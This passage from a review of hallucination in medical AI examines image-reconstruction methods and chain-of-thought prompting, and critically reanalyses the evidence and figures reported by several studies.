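| MRI, 3-fold, data fit plus smoothness penalty | 28.13 | 42 of 196 (21.4%) |

The newer CT network's PSNR was more than 2 dB higher than the older one's, yet sFRC flagged more of its patches. The FDA researchers acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false positives, so the newer network may not hallucinate more. These results come from images reconstructed with a sharp setting. The older network had 787 flagged patches on those images but 451 on images with the smooth setting used to train it, as one would expect if a poorly matched prior causes hallucinations.

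sFRC detects unfaithful patches, whether or not the errors in them are plausible. It flagged 39% of the patches produced by simple interpolation, which gives a blurred image that would fool nobody. Someone still has to decide which flagged patches would mislead a radiologist. When the FDA researchers reviewed the flagged MRI patches with a medical officer, they found an anomaly in the great majority, such as a lost sulcus or thickened grey matter. They also found errors that sFRC had missed.

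The last two rows of the table roughly compare methods with and without physics. The U-Net never uses k-space, while the other method fits its image to the k-space data. sFRC flagged almost the same number of patches for both, so fitting the data gave no visible advantage. However, the comparison covers only four scans, the two methods also have different priors, and the researchers tuned the cut-off separately for each. Bhadra and colleagues had also trained the U-Net on adult scans, which put it at a disadvantage with children's scans.

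The FDA researchers also tested Progressive Artifact Image Learning, which combines a learned prior, a hand-designed prior and a CT physics constraint. They used it to reconstruct a CT image from only 36 projections. At a cut-off of 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. At a cut-off of 0.50 and with smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and a comparison with the full scan confirmed false dark bands, bowel anomalies and soft tissues that seemed to merge. The method therefore reproduced the coarser structure well but got some of the finer structure wrong. The test shows that a physics-constrained method can still hallucinate. It does not show whether the constraint reduces hallucination, because the researchers did not run a version without it.

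sFRC needs a complete scan for comparison, so a hospital can't use it on a patient who has had only the fast scan. The FDA researchers propose that developers use it before release. Scores for whole images are not a good substitute, even when they were designed for hallucinations. The hallucination index, for example, is based on a statistical distance between AI images and reference images. In the MRI test, the U-Net's 3-fold images scored better by that distance than images from the full scan.

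### PI-MoCoNet and the 1 dB gain

In *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Model for MRI Brain Motion Correction*, Safari, Wang and colleagues (2025) present PI-MoCoNet, software that corrects image artifacts caused by patient movement. An MRI scanner fills k-space line by line, and if the patient moves, some lines no longer match the rest, which causes ringing and ghosts in the image. PI-MoCoNet uses two networks that are trained together. The first detects the corrupted lines in k-space, averaging its predictions along each line because motion affects the whole line. The second corrects the damaged image. It is a U-Net with added transformer blocks, which help it relate distant parts of the image.

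The second network learns by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 10 L₁ + 0.5 L_LPIPS + 100 L_dc

L₁ is the absolute difference between the corrected image and the true, motion-free image. L_LPIPS, the perceptual loss, measures visual similarity by comparing features that a separate pretrained network extracts from the two images. L_dc, the data-consistency loss, compares the two images in k-space on the lines that the first network marked as corrupted.

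The third loss, L_dc, has a misleading name because it compares the output with the true image, not with the patient's own measurements. As with any training loss, the software does not use it when correcting a new patient's scan. L_dc also applies only to the corrupted lines, so even in training it does not protect the uncorrupted ones. Safari and colleagues write that the design preserves unaltered regions and reduces the risk of hallucination, but they did not measure either effect.

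PI-MoCoNet was trained on 480 brain scans from the public IXI collection and tested on another 100 (11,980 image slices). The simulation of motion rotated the head by up to 7 degrees, shifted it by up to 5 mm, and replaced 5, 10 or 15 bands of k-space with the moved version, leaving the centre of k-space intact. PI-MoCoNet raised PSNR from 34.15 to 45.95 dB for minor artefacts, from 30.23 to 42.16 dB for moderate ones and from 27.99 to 36.01 dB for heavy ones. An ordinary U-Net reached 44.12, 40.36 and 34.53 dB, respectively. For heavy artefacts, another standard network, CycleGAN, came within 0.1 dB of PI-MoCoNet.

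A second dataset, MR-ART, has scans of 148 people who moved in the scanner, along with a motion-free scan of each. On these scans, PI-MoCoNet raised PSNR from 23.15 to 33.01 dB at the lower level of motion and from 21.23 to 31.72 dB at the higher level. These are large improvements on real motion, but PSNR does not measure how many false structures an image contains.

The often-quoted gain of about 1 dB comes from an ablation on the simulated data. Safari and colleagues trained the second network with one, two or all three losses. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

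| Losses used in training | Minor artefacts | Moderate artefacts | Heavy artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ only | 46.47 | 40.77 | 34.98 |
| L₁ and data consistency | 45.92 | 41.77 | 34.52 |
| L₁, data consistency and perceptual | 45.95 | 42.16 | 36.01 |

For heavy artefacts, the complete version's PSNR was 1.03 dB higher than that of the version with L₁ alone. When Safari and colleagues added just the data-consistency loss to L₁, PSNR fell by 0.46 dB, and it rose only when they added the perceptual loss as well. They did not train a version with L₁ and the perceptual loss alone, so the perceptual loss may account for the whole gain, or the two losses may work only together. The data-consistency loss did reduce the normalised squared error for heavy artefacts, from 0.53% to 0.46%, and it raised PSNR by 1.00 dB for moderate artefacts. For minor artefacts, L₁ alone had the best PSNR.

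Safari and colleagues play down the cases in which L₁ alone did better because, they say, its confidence intervals were noticeably wider. Their figures do not support this, since for heavy artefacts the interval is 0.16 dB wide with L₁ alone and 0.18 dB wide with the data-consistency loss added.

An increase of 1 dB means about a fifth less squared error in an image. A June 2026 review wrongly quotes it as a reduction in hallucination. Safari and colleagues did not count hallucinations in any version of their software, so their experiment cannot show whether the physics-based constraints made false structures more or less common.

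### DynamicDPS

*Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring hallucination. It covers low-field MRI, which uses weaker magnets and gives images with less detail and contrast. A network can learn to turn a low-field image into one that resembles a high-field image, but it may add structure that isn't there, especially if the input differs from the images it was trained on.

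DynamicDPS takes the output of such a network as a first guess and corrects it with a diffusion model trained on high-field scans. At each step, the diffusion model moves the image towards what a brain usually looks like in a high-field scan. The software then simulates the low-field scan that this brain would have produced and adjusts the image to reduce the mismatch with the patient's actual scan. A search procedure chooses the size of each adjustment. Since the first guess is already roughly right, the software can skip most of the diffusion process. It decides how much to skip based on how well the first guess fits the low-field scan.

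That check cannot detect an invented structure in the null space. Kim and colleagues call such hallucinations extrinsic and rely on the diffusion model's prior to remove them. They use the data-consistency step to remove intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the measurements. The constraint is also weaker than in ordinary MRI reconstruction, because the "measurement" is a finished low-field image and the forward model is an assumed mixture of blurring, lower resolution and altered contrast.

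The main test used 600 simulated low-field images from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans. Some matched the training conditions, and others had lower contrast or resolution. On the matching images, a U-Net alone reached a PSNR of 28 dB, and DynamicDPS raised this to 29. DynamicDPS helped more on the mismatched images, where it raised the U-Net's PSNR from 24 to 26 dB. A second network, ESRGAN, had dropped to 17 dB on these images, and DynamicDPS raised it to 26 as well.

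Kim and colleagues accept that such scores may not capture hallucinations, so they also used segmentation software to measure the volumes of brain structures in the images and compared them with the true volumes. DynamicDPS reduced the relative volume error by more than 15% in small structures such as the thalamus, hippocampus and putamen. A false volume could mislead a doctor who is assessing Alzheimer's disease, so this result is more relevant than a gain in decibels. But volume error is still a proxy for hallucination, because a blurred boundary can change the volume of the hippocampus without any hallucination. A network can also add a false sulcus in one place and erase a real one in another while leaving the total volume nearly unchanged.

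The volume comparison also can't isolate the effect of the physics, because DynamicDPS adds both a diffusion prior and a data-consistency step. The best evidence on the data-consistency step comes from a comparison with an older method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which used the same trained diffusion model but has a less elaborate data-consistency correction. When DynamicDPS was run in full, without a first guess, it reached 27 dB and an SSIM of 0.86 on the mismatched images, compared with 26 dB and 0.81 for DPS. A stronger correction therefore seems to make the images more accurate, though these are again scores for whole images.

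Kim and colleagues compared the results on real low-field scans only by eye. They report no visible hallucinations and judge one output to have better contrast than the high-field scan they made it from, but a good-looking image is weak evidence that the output is free of hallucinations.

### Changing the prior and leaving the physics alone

The hallucination-aware method of Jin and colleagues also starts from DPS. Its Robust Prior Update changes the move that the diffusion model proposes at each step. The software first takes a small step in the direction opposite to the proposed move and has the model propose a second move from there. It then applies the second move to the image as it was before the small step, and the usual measurement correction follows. This is meant to avoid relying on a proposal that holds only at one exact point.

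They tested the method on 1,000 photographs of faces, and three readers compared its output with that of DPS. In the hardest task, filling in a large missing square, a majority of readers preferred the new method for 68 photographs and DPS for 6. The paper's headline figure of 91.9% is the new method's share of those 74. Neither method had a majority for the other 926 photographs, so a majority preferred the new method in about 7% of all cases.

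When the readers could also see the true photograph, they preferred the new method for 102 faces and DPS for 10. Seeing the true photograph had a clearer effect when the task involved blurred photographs: readers preferred the new method 7 times and DPS 6 times without it, but 25 times and 4 times with it. Readers apparently could not see some differences in faithfulness without the true photograph for comparison. The new method's faces were closer to the true photographs but scored slightly worse on a standard measure of realism.

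The results on faces suggest that a better prior can reduce unsupported detail without changing the measurement correction. The method did not clearly transfer to ImageNet's broader set of photographs. Readers preferred it for 8 blurred images and DPS for 3, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers can also improve the prior with other information about the patient. PET images are noisy because scanners count a limited number of radioactive decays. Xia and colleagues show a PET denoising network that created false lesions, and their DREAM report lists structural priors among the potential remedies. In anatomically informed PET denoising, for example, a network receives the patient's MRI or CT along with the noisy PET image, so it has real organ boundaries to work from.

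This makes the prior more specific to the patient, but it is not a measurement constraint. An MRI can show the edge of the liver, but not how much tracer the liver took up. In discussing software that creates PET images from other scans, Xia and colleagues note that functional abnormalities can appear before any structural change or without one. If a small tumour is active on PET but looks normal on MRI, an anatomical prior could cause the network to smooth it away. To check the image against the patient's PET data, the software would still have to predict the scanner's measurements from the image.

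### Provoking hallucinations on purpose

Tests on ordinary scans show how a network behaves with typical noise. To test the worst case, Buğday, Saeys and Peck searched for tiny, noise-like changes to the scanner's data that would make a network add a false structure to the image. They tested a U-Net and an end-to-end variational network, which is an unrolled network with the physics built in, on knee and brain scans from fastMRI.

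When Buğday and colleagues applied a plain inverse Fourier transform, the altered data gave almost the same picture as the original, but reconstructions from both networks often contained false structures. Some of these spread well beyond the intended spot and resembled sulci or changed the shape of the knee joint. On brain scans, the variational network's images changed much less than the U-Net's. On knee scans, which network's images changed more depended on the score used. The physics in the variational network may therefore offer some protection, but it did not prevent hallucination.

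Buğday and colleagues then tried to detect the false images without a reference. They compared each network's output with a classical reconstruction of the same data, using PSNR, SSIM and a third error score. The scores for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could reliably separate them. These scores only compare images, so they do not show whether the false images still fitted the k-space data. If they did not, a strict data-consistency check could have caught some of them.

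The paper concludes that ordinary noise could trigger such errors in practice. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because a deliberate search finds changes that random noise might almost never produce. Researchers also disagree about whether neural networks are unusually fragile. Buğday and colleagues cite one study that found classical methods were also vulnerable and another that found neural networks resilient.

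### Lesions as the test

A radiologist would want to know whether a constraint preserves lesions. Safari, Kim and their colleagues did not have radiologists search their images for lesions, and the readers in Jin's study compared everyday photographs. The medical officer in the sFRC study judged anatomy, but mostly in patches that the software had already flagged. Readers in the liver study by Jensen and colleagues did search for metastases, but the study did not compare the same network with and without a constraint.

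For such a comparison, readers would need complete scans as well as the AI images. Xia and colleagues suggest that readers draw a box around each suspected hallucination and describe it in a few words, since a rating from 1 to 5 for the whole image does not record what is wrong or where. To their knowledge, nuclear medicine has no collection of images with hallucinations marked.

The FDA researchers propose a cheaper test for future work. Public collections such as fastMRI+ contain scans on which experts have already marked lesions and other abnormalities. A developer could reconstruct these scans with several methods and run the same detection software on each set of images. If a method erases lesions or adds false ones, the software should perform worse on its images.

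## Does chain-of-thought prompting reduce medical hallucination in text tasks?

A language model can write a false report from an accurate image, and constraints on image reconstruction can't prevent this. Chain-of-thought prompting acts on the text the model generates, often just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Text-only tasks test the method most cleanly because a wrong answer can't come from misreading an image.

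### How written steps can help or harm

Each word that a language model generates depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. When a model answers immediately, it draws the answer a from the probabilities p(a | question). If it writes steps s₁ to sₙ first, it draws the answer from

p(a | question, s₁, …, sₙ)

True and relevant steps make a correct answer more likely, while a false step can pull the answer in the wrong direction.

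HLTH (2026), a healthcare conference company, published an analysis of a case that several models got wrong. The case involved a dry cough and enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause one. A simplified question of the same kind might read: "A woman has had a dry cough for six weeks. She started taking enalapril four weeks ago. What is the most likely cause of the cough?"

A model that answers immediately may well blame the enalapril, because medical texts so often mention the drug and the cough together. A model that writes steps might produce this:

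1. The cough began six weeks ago.
2. The patient took her first dose of enalapril four weeks ago.
3. The cough is two weeks older than the treatment, so enalapril did not start it.
4. Other common causes are asthma, acid reflux and mucus dripping from the nose.

The first two steps compare the dates, which exposes the contradiction in the obvious answer. But if the model had written in step 1 that the cough began after the first dose, the later steps would have built on that error and produced a convincing argument for the wrong answer. The analysis published by HLTH lists this mistake. It also describes a case in which the reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly established that the cough came first, but the final answer did not take this into account. Some models recommended stopping the enalapril, which could leave a patient with uncontrolled blood pressure.

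A longer chain of thought has more steps that can be wrong. If an answer depends on five steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time. Real chains can do better because models sometimes correct earlier steps, so only experiments can show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

The written steps may also differ from the process that produced the answer. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues), a test of medical reasoning, therefore checks whether the steps agree with the answer and with medical facts. It separately measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user suggests.

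### The main experiment

Much of the case for chain-of-thought prompting in medicine comes from a single study. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 sources, of which only five reported experiments. It lists a chain-of-thought result for only one of those five, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, who are not the group behind DynamicDPS. The study has an earlier and a later version, which tested different foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and report different numbers.

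The earlier version describes the method in detail. The researchers used Med-HALT, a set of medical questions divided into seven tasks. Three of these test reasoning:

- In the False Confidence Test, the model receives a question with a randomly suggested answer and has to judge whether that answer is right.
- In the None of the Above test, it has to notice that every option is wrong.
- In the Fake Questions Test, it has to recognise a question that makes no sense.

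The other four tasks test how well the model remembers references in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The model must give the web link for an abstract or a title, or the title for a link or an identification number. None of the seven tasks includes an image or requires a radiology report. The reasoning tasks mostly test for false medical claims made from text (mode 4 of the five failure modes), so the results provide little evidence about the other modes.

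The researchers ran the models under five conditions. In the base condition, the model received only the question. The second added an instruction to act as a medical expert and avoid assumptions. The third added "Let's think step by step" to the question. The fourth used a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieved relevant facts from a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked medical concepts, and added them to the question. The fifth gave the model results from a Google search.

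A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −0.25. If a is the share of correct answers, the average score is

S = a − 0.25(1 − a)

so a model with 80 right answers out of 100 scores 0.75. The researchers call this a hallucination score, but it measures accuracy. A model that picks the right option and invents a reason for it still gets the full point.

A second score used UMLSBERT, a model that converts medical text into lists of numbers, to measure how similar the output was to the correct answer and to the original question, then averaged the two similarities. This could favour chain-of-thought prompting even if it doesn't reduce hallucination, because a model that writes out its steps usually repeats parts of the question. Two sentences can also score as very similar but differ in the one word that matters, such as "left" or "right".

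On these measures, recent general-purpose models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash already scored high, and the step-by-step instruction produced "moderate but consistent gains". Telling the models to act as experts also helped, sometimes on top of the step-by-step instruction. Retrieval from the knowledge graph helped less when a model had difficulty reconciling the retrieved facts with what it had learned in training.

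Internet search gave mixed results. With search results, Gemini 2.0 Thinking hallucinated least of all the models, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gained less. Search should help most with the PubMed tasks, because a model that never learned a paper's identification number can't work it out by reasoning. A score that combines reasoning and memory tasks can hide which tasks benefit from search, and this matters when choosing between chain-of-thought prompting and a search tool.

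### What the figure of 86.4% counts

The later version covers 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised in medicine, and again uses seven tasks. Its abstract reports that chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons tested, after correction for the chance successes expected when running many tests. This figure is a share of comparisons, so it is wrong to quote it as an 86.4% reduction in hallucinations.

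A figure of 86.4% requires at least 22 comparisons, with a significant reduction in 19 of them. That would fit two comparisons for each of the 11 models, although 38 out of 44 gives the same percentage. The figure can't come from one comparison per model on each of the seven tasks, because no whole number out of 77 gives 86.4%.

Suppose a model hallucinates in 20% of its answers in each of 22 comparisons, and prompting lowers the rate to 19% in 19 of them but not in the other three. With enough questions, a drop of one percentage point can be statistically significant, so the researchers could truthfully report that prompting helped in 86.4% of comparisons. But the average rate would have fallen only from 20% to 19.1%, whereas an 86.4% reduction would have brought it down to 2.7%.

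For some models the improvement was much larger than one point. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97% with chain-of-thought prompting, and Heydari and Alavi give the higher figure as 97.9%. By that figure, its error rate fell from 12.4% to about 2.1%, a relative reduction of 83%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best performers, so its improvement can't be taken as the average for all 11 models.

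Heydari and Alavi also quote a study of urology questions by Sriram and colleagues, in which a system with RAG gave better responses than the same kind of model without it in 88.5% of cases. This figure can be misread in the same way, because it is also a share of wins and doesn't measure how much better the responses were.

### What physicians found in the answers

The earlier version also includes a test on 20 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five models each had to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise then marked hallucinations and graded their risk from none to catastrophic. The table gives the reported hallucination rates.

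| Model | Ordering events | Laboratory results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 12.3% | not stated |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. A rate of 0.25% can't be a share of 20 cases, so it must be based on a smaller unit or an average of several judgements. GPT-4o had a higher rate on diagnosis than on laboratory results, although the researchers say diagnosis had the lowest rate for every model. They also give a second figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash's diagnoses (2.25%) and acknowledge a possible discrepancy in the data.

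The annotators often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the risk. In one case, GPT-4o listed the events in the illness of a man with weakness, bruising and bleeding gums. One annotator objected that the list left out stomach surgery six years earlier, which was important for the diagnosis. Another criticised how it handled two visits to the doctor, and a third thought it had misplaced findings from the clinic and the emergency department. At least some of the "hallucinations" in this test are therefore omissions of real facts, such as the surgery, rather than false additions.

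The test did not compare answers with and without chain-of-thought prompting, so it can't show what prompting does, but it gives some idea of where models fail. The later version reports that 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations came from faulty reasoning about causes or time, and the rest from gaps in knowledge. This fits the enalapril example and seems to favour having the model write out its steps. But a case record already contains the dates and test results, so a task of sorting them will naturally produce more errors of reasoning than of knowledge. A model asked about a rare bone tumour, with no record to consult, might fail mostly because it lacks the facts.

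The study's survey results also need careful reading. Heydari and Alavi report that 91.8% of physicians had encountered AI hallucinations. According to the earlier version, only 23 of the 75 respondents were physicians, and the rest included 29 medical researchers and 15 data scientists or analysts. The later abstract adds that 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. In the earlier version, 50 of the 59 people (84.7%) who rated the impact of the hallucinations they had encountered chose something other than "no impact". If the later figure comes from this question, it includes 22 people who rated the impact as low.

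### Does medical training make models worse?

In the later version, the median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The reported test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings with a medical model. The researchers conclude that safety comes from the broad knowledge and reasoning ability that models acquire in large-scale training rather than from narrow specialisation. The gap is clear, but the comparison can't show that medical training caused it.

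The groups differ in age and size as well as in training. The medical models in the earlier version were PMC-LLaMA, AlphaCare-13B and MedAlpaca-13B, all based on LLaMA, a model family Meta introduced in 2023. The last two have 13 billion parameters each. The general models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of theirs. A medical model from 2023 would probably perform worse than these models regardless of its medical training.

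MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, is a newer medical model. Heydari and Alavi give its score as 61.9%, the top of the abstract's range for medical models, as one would expect if age explains part of the gap. They compare it with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97.9%, but Gemini reached that score with chain-of-thought prompting. If MedGemma answered without such prompting, the fairer comparison is Gemini's score without it, 87.6%.

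To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to train a copy of a general model on medical text and give both models the same questions. Comparing a small old model with a large new one can't replace this test.

Newer comparisons at least test systems closer in age. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, which appears to describe the published version of this work, the best general model answered 97.4% of medical exam questions correctly, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%,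 while the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

General models can therefore beat specialised products of the same period. But a clinical product's score can depend on more than medical training. Its underlying model, the sources it can search and the style of its answers could each lower the score. The tests measured accuracy and response quality, not hallucination rates.

A model's size can matter less than its access to the right information. In the urology study by Sriram and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and RAG outperformed one with 70 billion parameters and no RAG. The system also declined to answer about "Aadhises", a disease the researchers had made up. The study used only 150 questions, but its result casts doubt on the idea that only large-scale general training protects against hallucination.

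### False details in the question

Chain-of-thought prompting can expose a contradiction between two facts in a question, but it is less likely to expose a single false fact that is consistent with the rest. For example, if a doctor enters a laboratory test that does not exist, a model that begins by listing the findings will copy the test into its first step.

Researchers tested this weakness with 300 simulated cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, sign or disease. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the false detail. Across six models, the average rate was 66% with standard settings and 44% with a prompt designed to reduce hallucination. For GPT-4o, the best model, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. These results are more informative than the 86.4% because they show how much hallucination fell. However, the prompt was a general warning against hallucination,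 so the experiment shows that prompt wording affects hallucination but does not test chain-of-thought prompting.

Hallucination is rarer outside tests designed to provoke it. Respan, a software vendor, cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% for summaries of real clinical encounters. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major. A prompt that cuts hallucination by 22 percentage points in a test designed to provoke it can't achieve the same reduction where the starting rate is 1.47%.

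More demanding tasks raise the hallucination rate again. Lu, Liu and colleagues argue in *MHB*, a benchmark of complex clinical tasks, that Med-HALT represents realistic clinical work poorly. The best model they tested still hallucinated at a rate of 29.1%. This is consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of over 97% on another set of questions, but it means that the higher score is not an estimate of the share of hospital reports that would be free of hallucination.

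### Models that already reason

The step-by-step instruction became popular when most models answered immediately. Developers now train many models, often by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses, and training makes the rewarded ones, such as those with correct answers, more likely. Users don't have to ask for the steps, and products often hide them or show only a summary.

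Chain-of-thought prompting should help less if a model already reasons by default. The moderate gains of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier version are consistent with this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise of about ten points is not, because that model also reasons by default. The prompt may have made it reason for longer or answer in a form that was easier to score. A test that held the amount of reasoning constant and had physicians check the statements could distinguish these explanations. A high starting score also limits the gain from any prompt, since a model that already answers 97.4% of exam questions correctly can gain at most 2.6 points on that exam.

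Built-in reasoning does not reliably prevent hallucination either. In the physicians' test, o1 reasoned before answering and had almost no hallucinations, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no built-in reasoning mode, did nearly as well. A clinical pharmacy study by Li and colleagues, summarised by Heydari and Alavi, tested eight AI systems on four scenarios. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored highest overall, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged that the patient's sex was inconsistent with the diagnosis, a contradiction that written steps should reveal. Three-quarters of the systems missed reasons not to give a drug. Four scenarios are too few to give reliable error rates. Respan reports that when the question contained a planted false detail, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 65%, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. This evidence is second-hand, from a vendor's blog, and GPT-5 can run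 with more or less reasoning, so the result justifies further testing but little more.

A model can give the right final answer despite poor reasoning. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported on a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The same models consistently did badly at the earlier steps, when a doctor has to consider several possible diagnoses with only part of the evidence. A study that scores only the final diagnosis would miss this weakness, which matters in radiology because radiologists often work with incomplete information.

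A prompt can still specify which steps a reasoning model should take. For the enalapril question, it could require the model to list every date with the supporting words from the record, put the events in order, and check the proposed cause against that order. It could also allow the model to answer that the record is inconclusive or that the question contains a mistake. These instructions are more specific than "think step by step", and they produce a list that a person can compare with the record. They can't guarantee that the final answer will follow from the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, established the right order of events but didn't base its answer on it.

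Checking each reasoning step against an outside source can stop a false medical fact in an early step from causing errors in later ones, provided that the source is right. In a method called Chain-of-Knowledge, the model first drafts its reasoning, and software then looks up relevant facts and has the model correct each step before it continues. Kim and colleagues cite an average improvement in accuracy of 4.9% over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, across medical, physical and biological questions. But textbooks and databases do not record when a particular patient started to cough, so statements about the patient still have to be checked against the patient's own record.

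## Does step-by-step reasoning help when the model must read an image?

In a text-only question, someone has already described the findings, but a vision-language model has to extract them from the image, and the steps it writes depend on what it extracted. Salehi and colleagues warn that errors in interpreting the image carry over into the text, where only expert review can tell the resulting report from an accurate one. Visual errors and reasoning errors need different remedies, and a model's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind it made.

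### From a misread image to a coherent report

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, divide the process into three stages. An encoder turns the image into a series of numbers, z. The model then describes in words what those numbers represent, and finally it reasons from the description, d, to an answer, a. A direct answer comes from the probabilities p(a | question, z). With chain of thought, the answer comes from

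p(a | question, z, d, s)

where s stands for the reasoning steps. The encoded image is still available at the end, so the model could in principle correct its description. But Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that models rely less on the image and more on their own text as the chain grows.

Suppose a man with swollen ankles has a normal chest radiograph. The costophrenic angle, the corner where the lung meets the diaphragm and the ribs, is sharp on both sides, as it should be. The model writes:

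1. The right costophrenic angle is blunted.
2. Blunting of this angle usually means fluid around the lung.
3. Fluid around the lung and swollen ankles together suggest heart failure.
4. Report: small right pleural effusion, probably due to heart failure.

Only step 1 is false. Steps 2 to 4 would be reasonable if it were true, so someone who checks only the text will find nothing wrong. The steps also make the report more convincing because they connect the false finding to a real symptom. A person has to look at one corner of the radiograph to find the error, and even that fails if reconstruction software has already altered the image.

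In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) read models' explanations by hand and found that when a model misread the image at the start, its reasoning often amplified the error instead of correcting it. Some correct answers also came with descriptions of features the image did not contain.

### Direct answers compared with written steps

Most experiments use visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question such as "Is there a fracture?" Wu and colleagues tested seven models on five medical question sets. They asked the models for either a brief answer (a single word or phrase) or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. The table gives each model's average accuracy.

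| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4 | 59.1 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2 | 58.2 | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4 | 61.9 | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4 | 62.1 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 67.0 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 46.2 | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4 | 57.0 | −1.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. The exception was InternVL3 on pathology images, where the score rose by less than a tenth of a point. On VQA-RAD, which contains only radiology questions, scores fell by 2.2 to 12.5 points. But the same instruction improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on non-medical images, so poor reasoning about images in general doesn't fully explain the losses.

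The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Hulu-Med fell from 67.1% to 43.8% on the pathology set, but a model that has learned to give short answers may handle a longer format badly, and automatic marking may miss a correct answer in a long response. Some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, can also reason internally before they give a one-word answer, so the one-word condition may still include some reasoning.

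Gu and colleagues also found that chain of thought lowered accuracy on about 100 questions from VQA-RAD and a set based on cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The one exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. They suggest that a smaller model benefits more from the structure, but on 100 questions the gain is only two to five extra correct answers, so it could be chance. They also tested another OpenAI model, o3, with different amounts of reasoning on OmniMedVQA, a large set covering many types of medical image, and found that more reasoning brought only minor and inconsistent improvements.

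The choice of test questions may put step-by-step reasoning at a disadvantage. Clinicians who rated the question sets for Gu and colleagues judged that VQA-RAD requires the image but little inference, and that OmniMedVQA requires little use of the image and little inference. Written steps can't help much when the question is which organ the picture shows. There is some evidence that they could help more on questions that require more inference. *MedProb* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a model's internal activity. Prompting did better on questions that required combining several visible features into a diagnosis, such as heart failure in a heart specimen. This suggests that chain of thought should be tested against direct answers on such questions, which *MedProb* did not do.

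Drafting a whole report requires more inference, but the evidence on it is more limited. Gu and colleagues had general-purpose models draft reports for chest radiographs from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. They scored the drafts with RadGraph F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a draft's findings match those in the radiologist's report. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 0.153. The reasoning models o4-mini, GPT-5 and o3 scored 0.148, 0.140 and 0.135. MedVersa, a specialised medical model, has a score of 0.273 on a public leaderboard. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so the scores can't isolate its effect, but they don't suggest that reasoning makes up for weak image reading.

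### Is the problem in the seeing?

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues blurred images from OmniMedVQA. As the blur increased, accuracy fell much faster with chain of thought than with direct answers. The same happened when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Writing out steps may make a model depend more on the image. But a model that still answers correctly with a black image must be getting the answer from somewhere else, so part of the advantage of direct answers in the table may come from textual cues. Another possible explanation for the faster drop is that models writing out their steps more often reported that nothing was visible, which would count as a wrong answer even though it is the right response.

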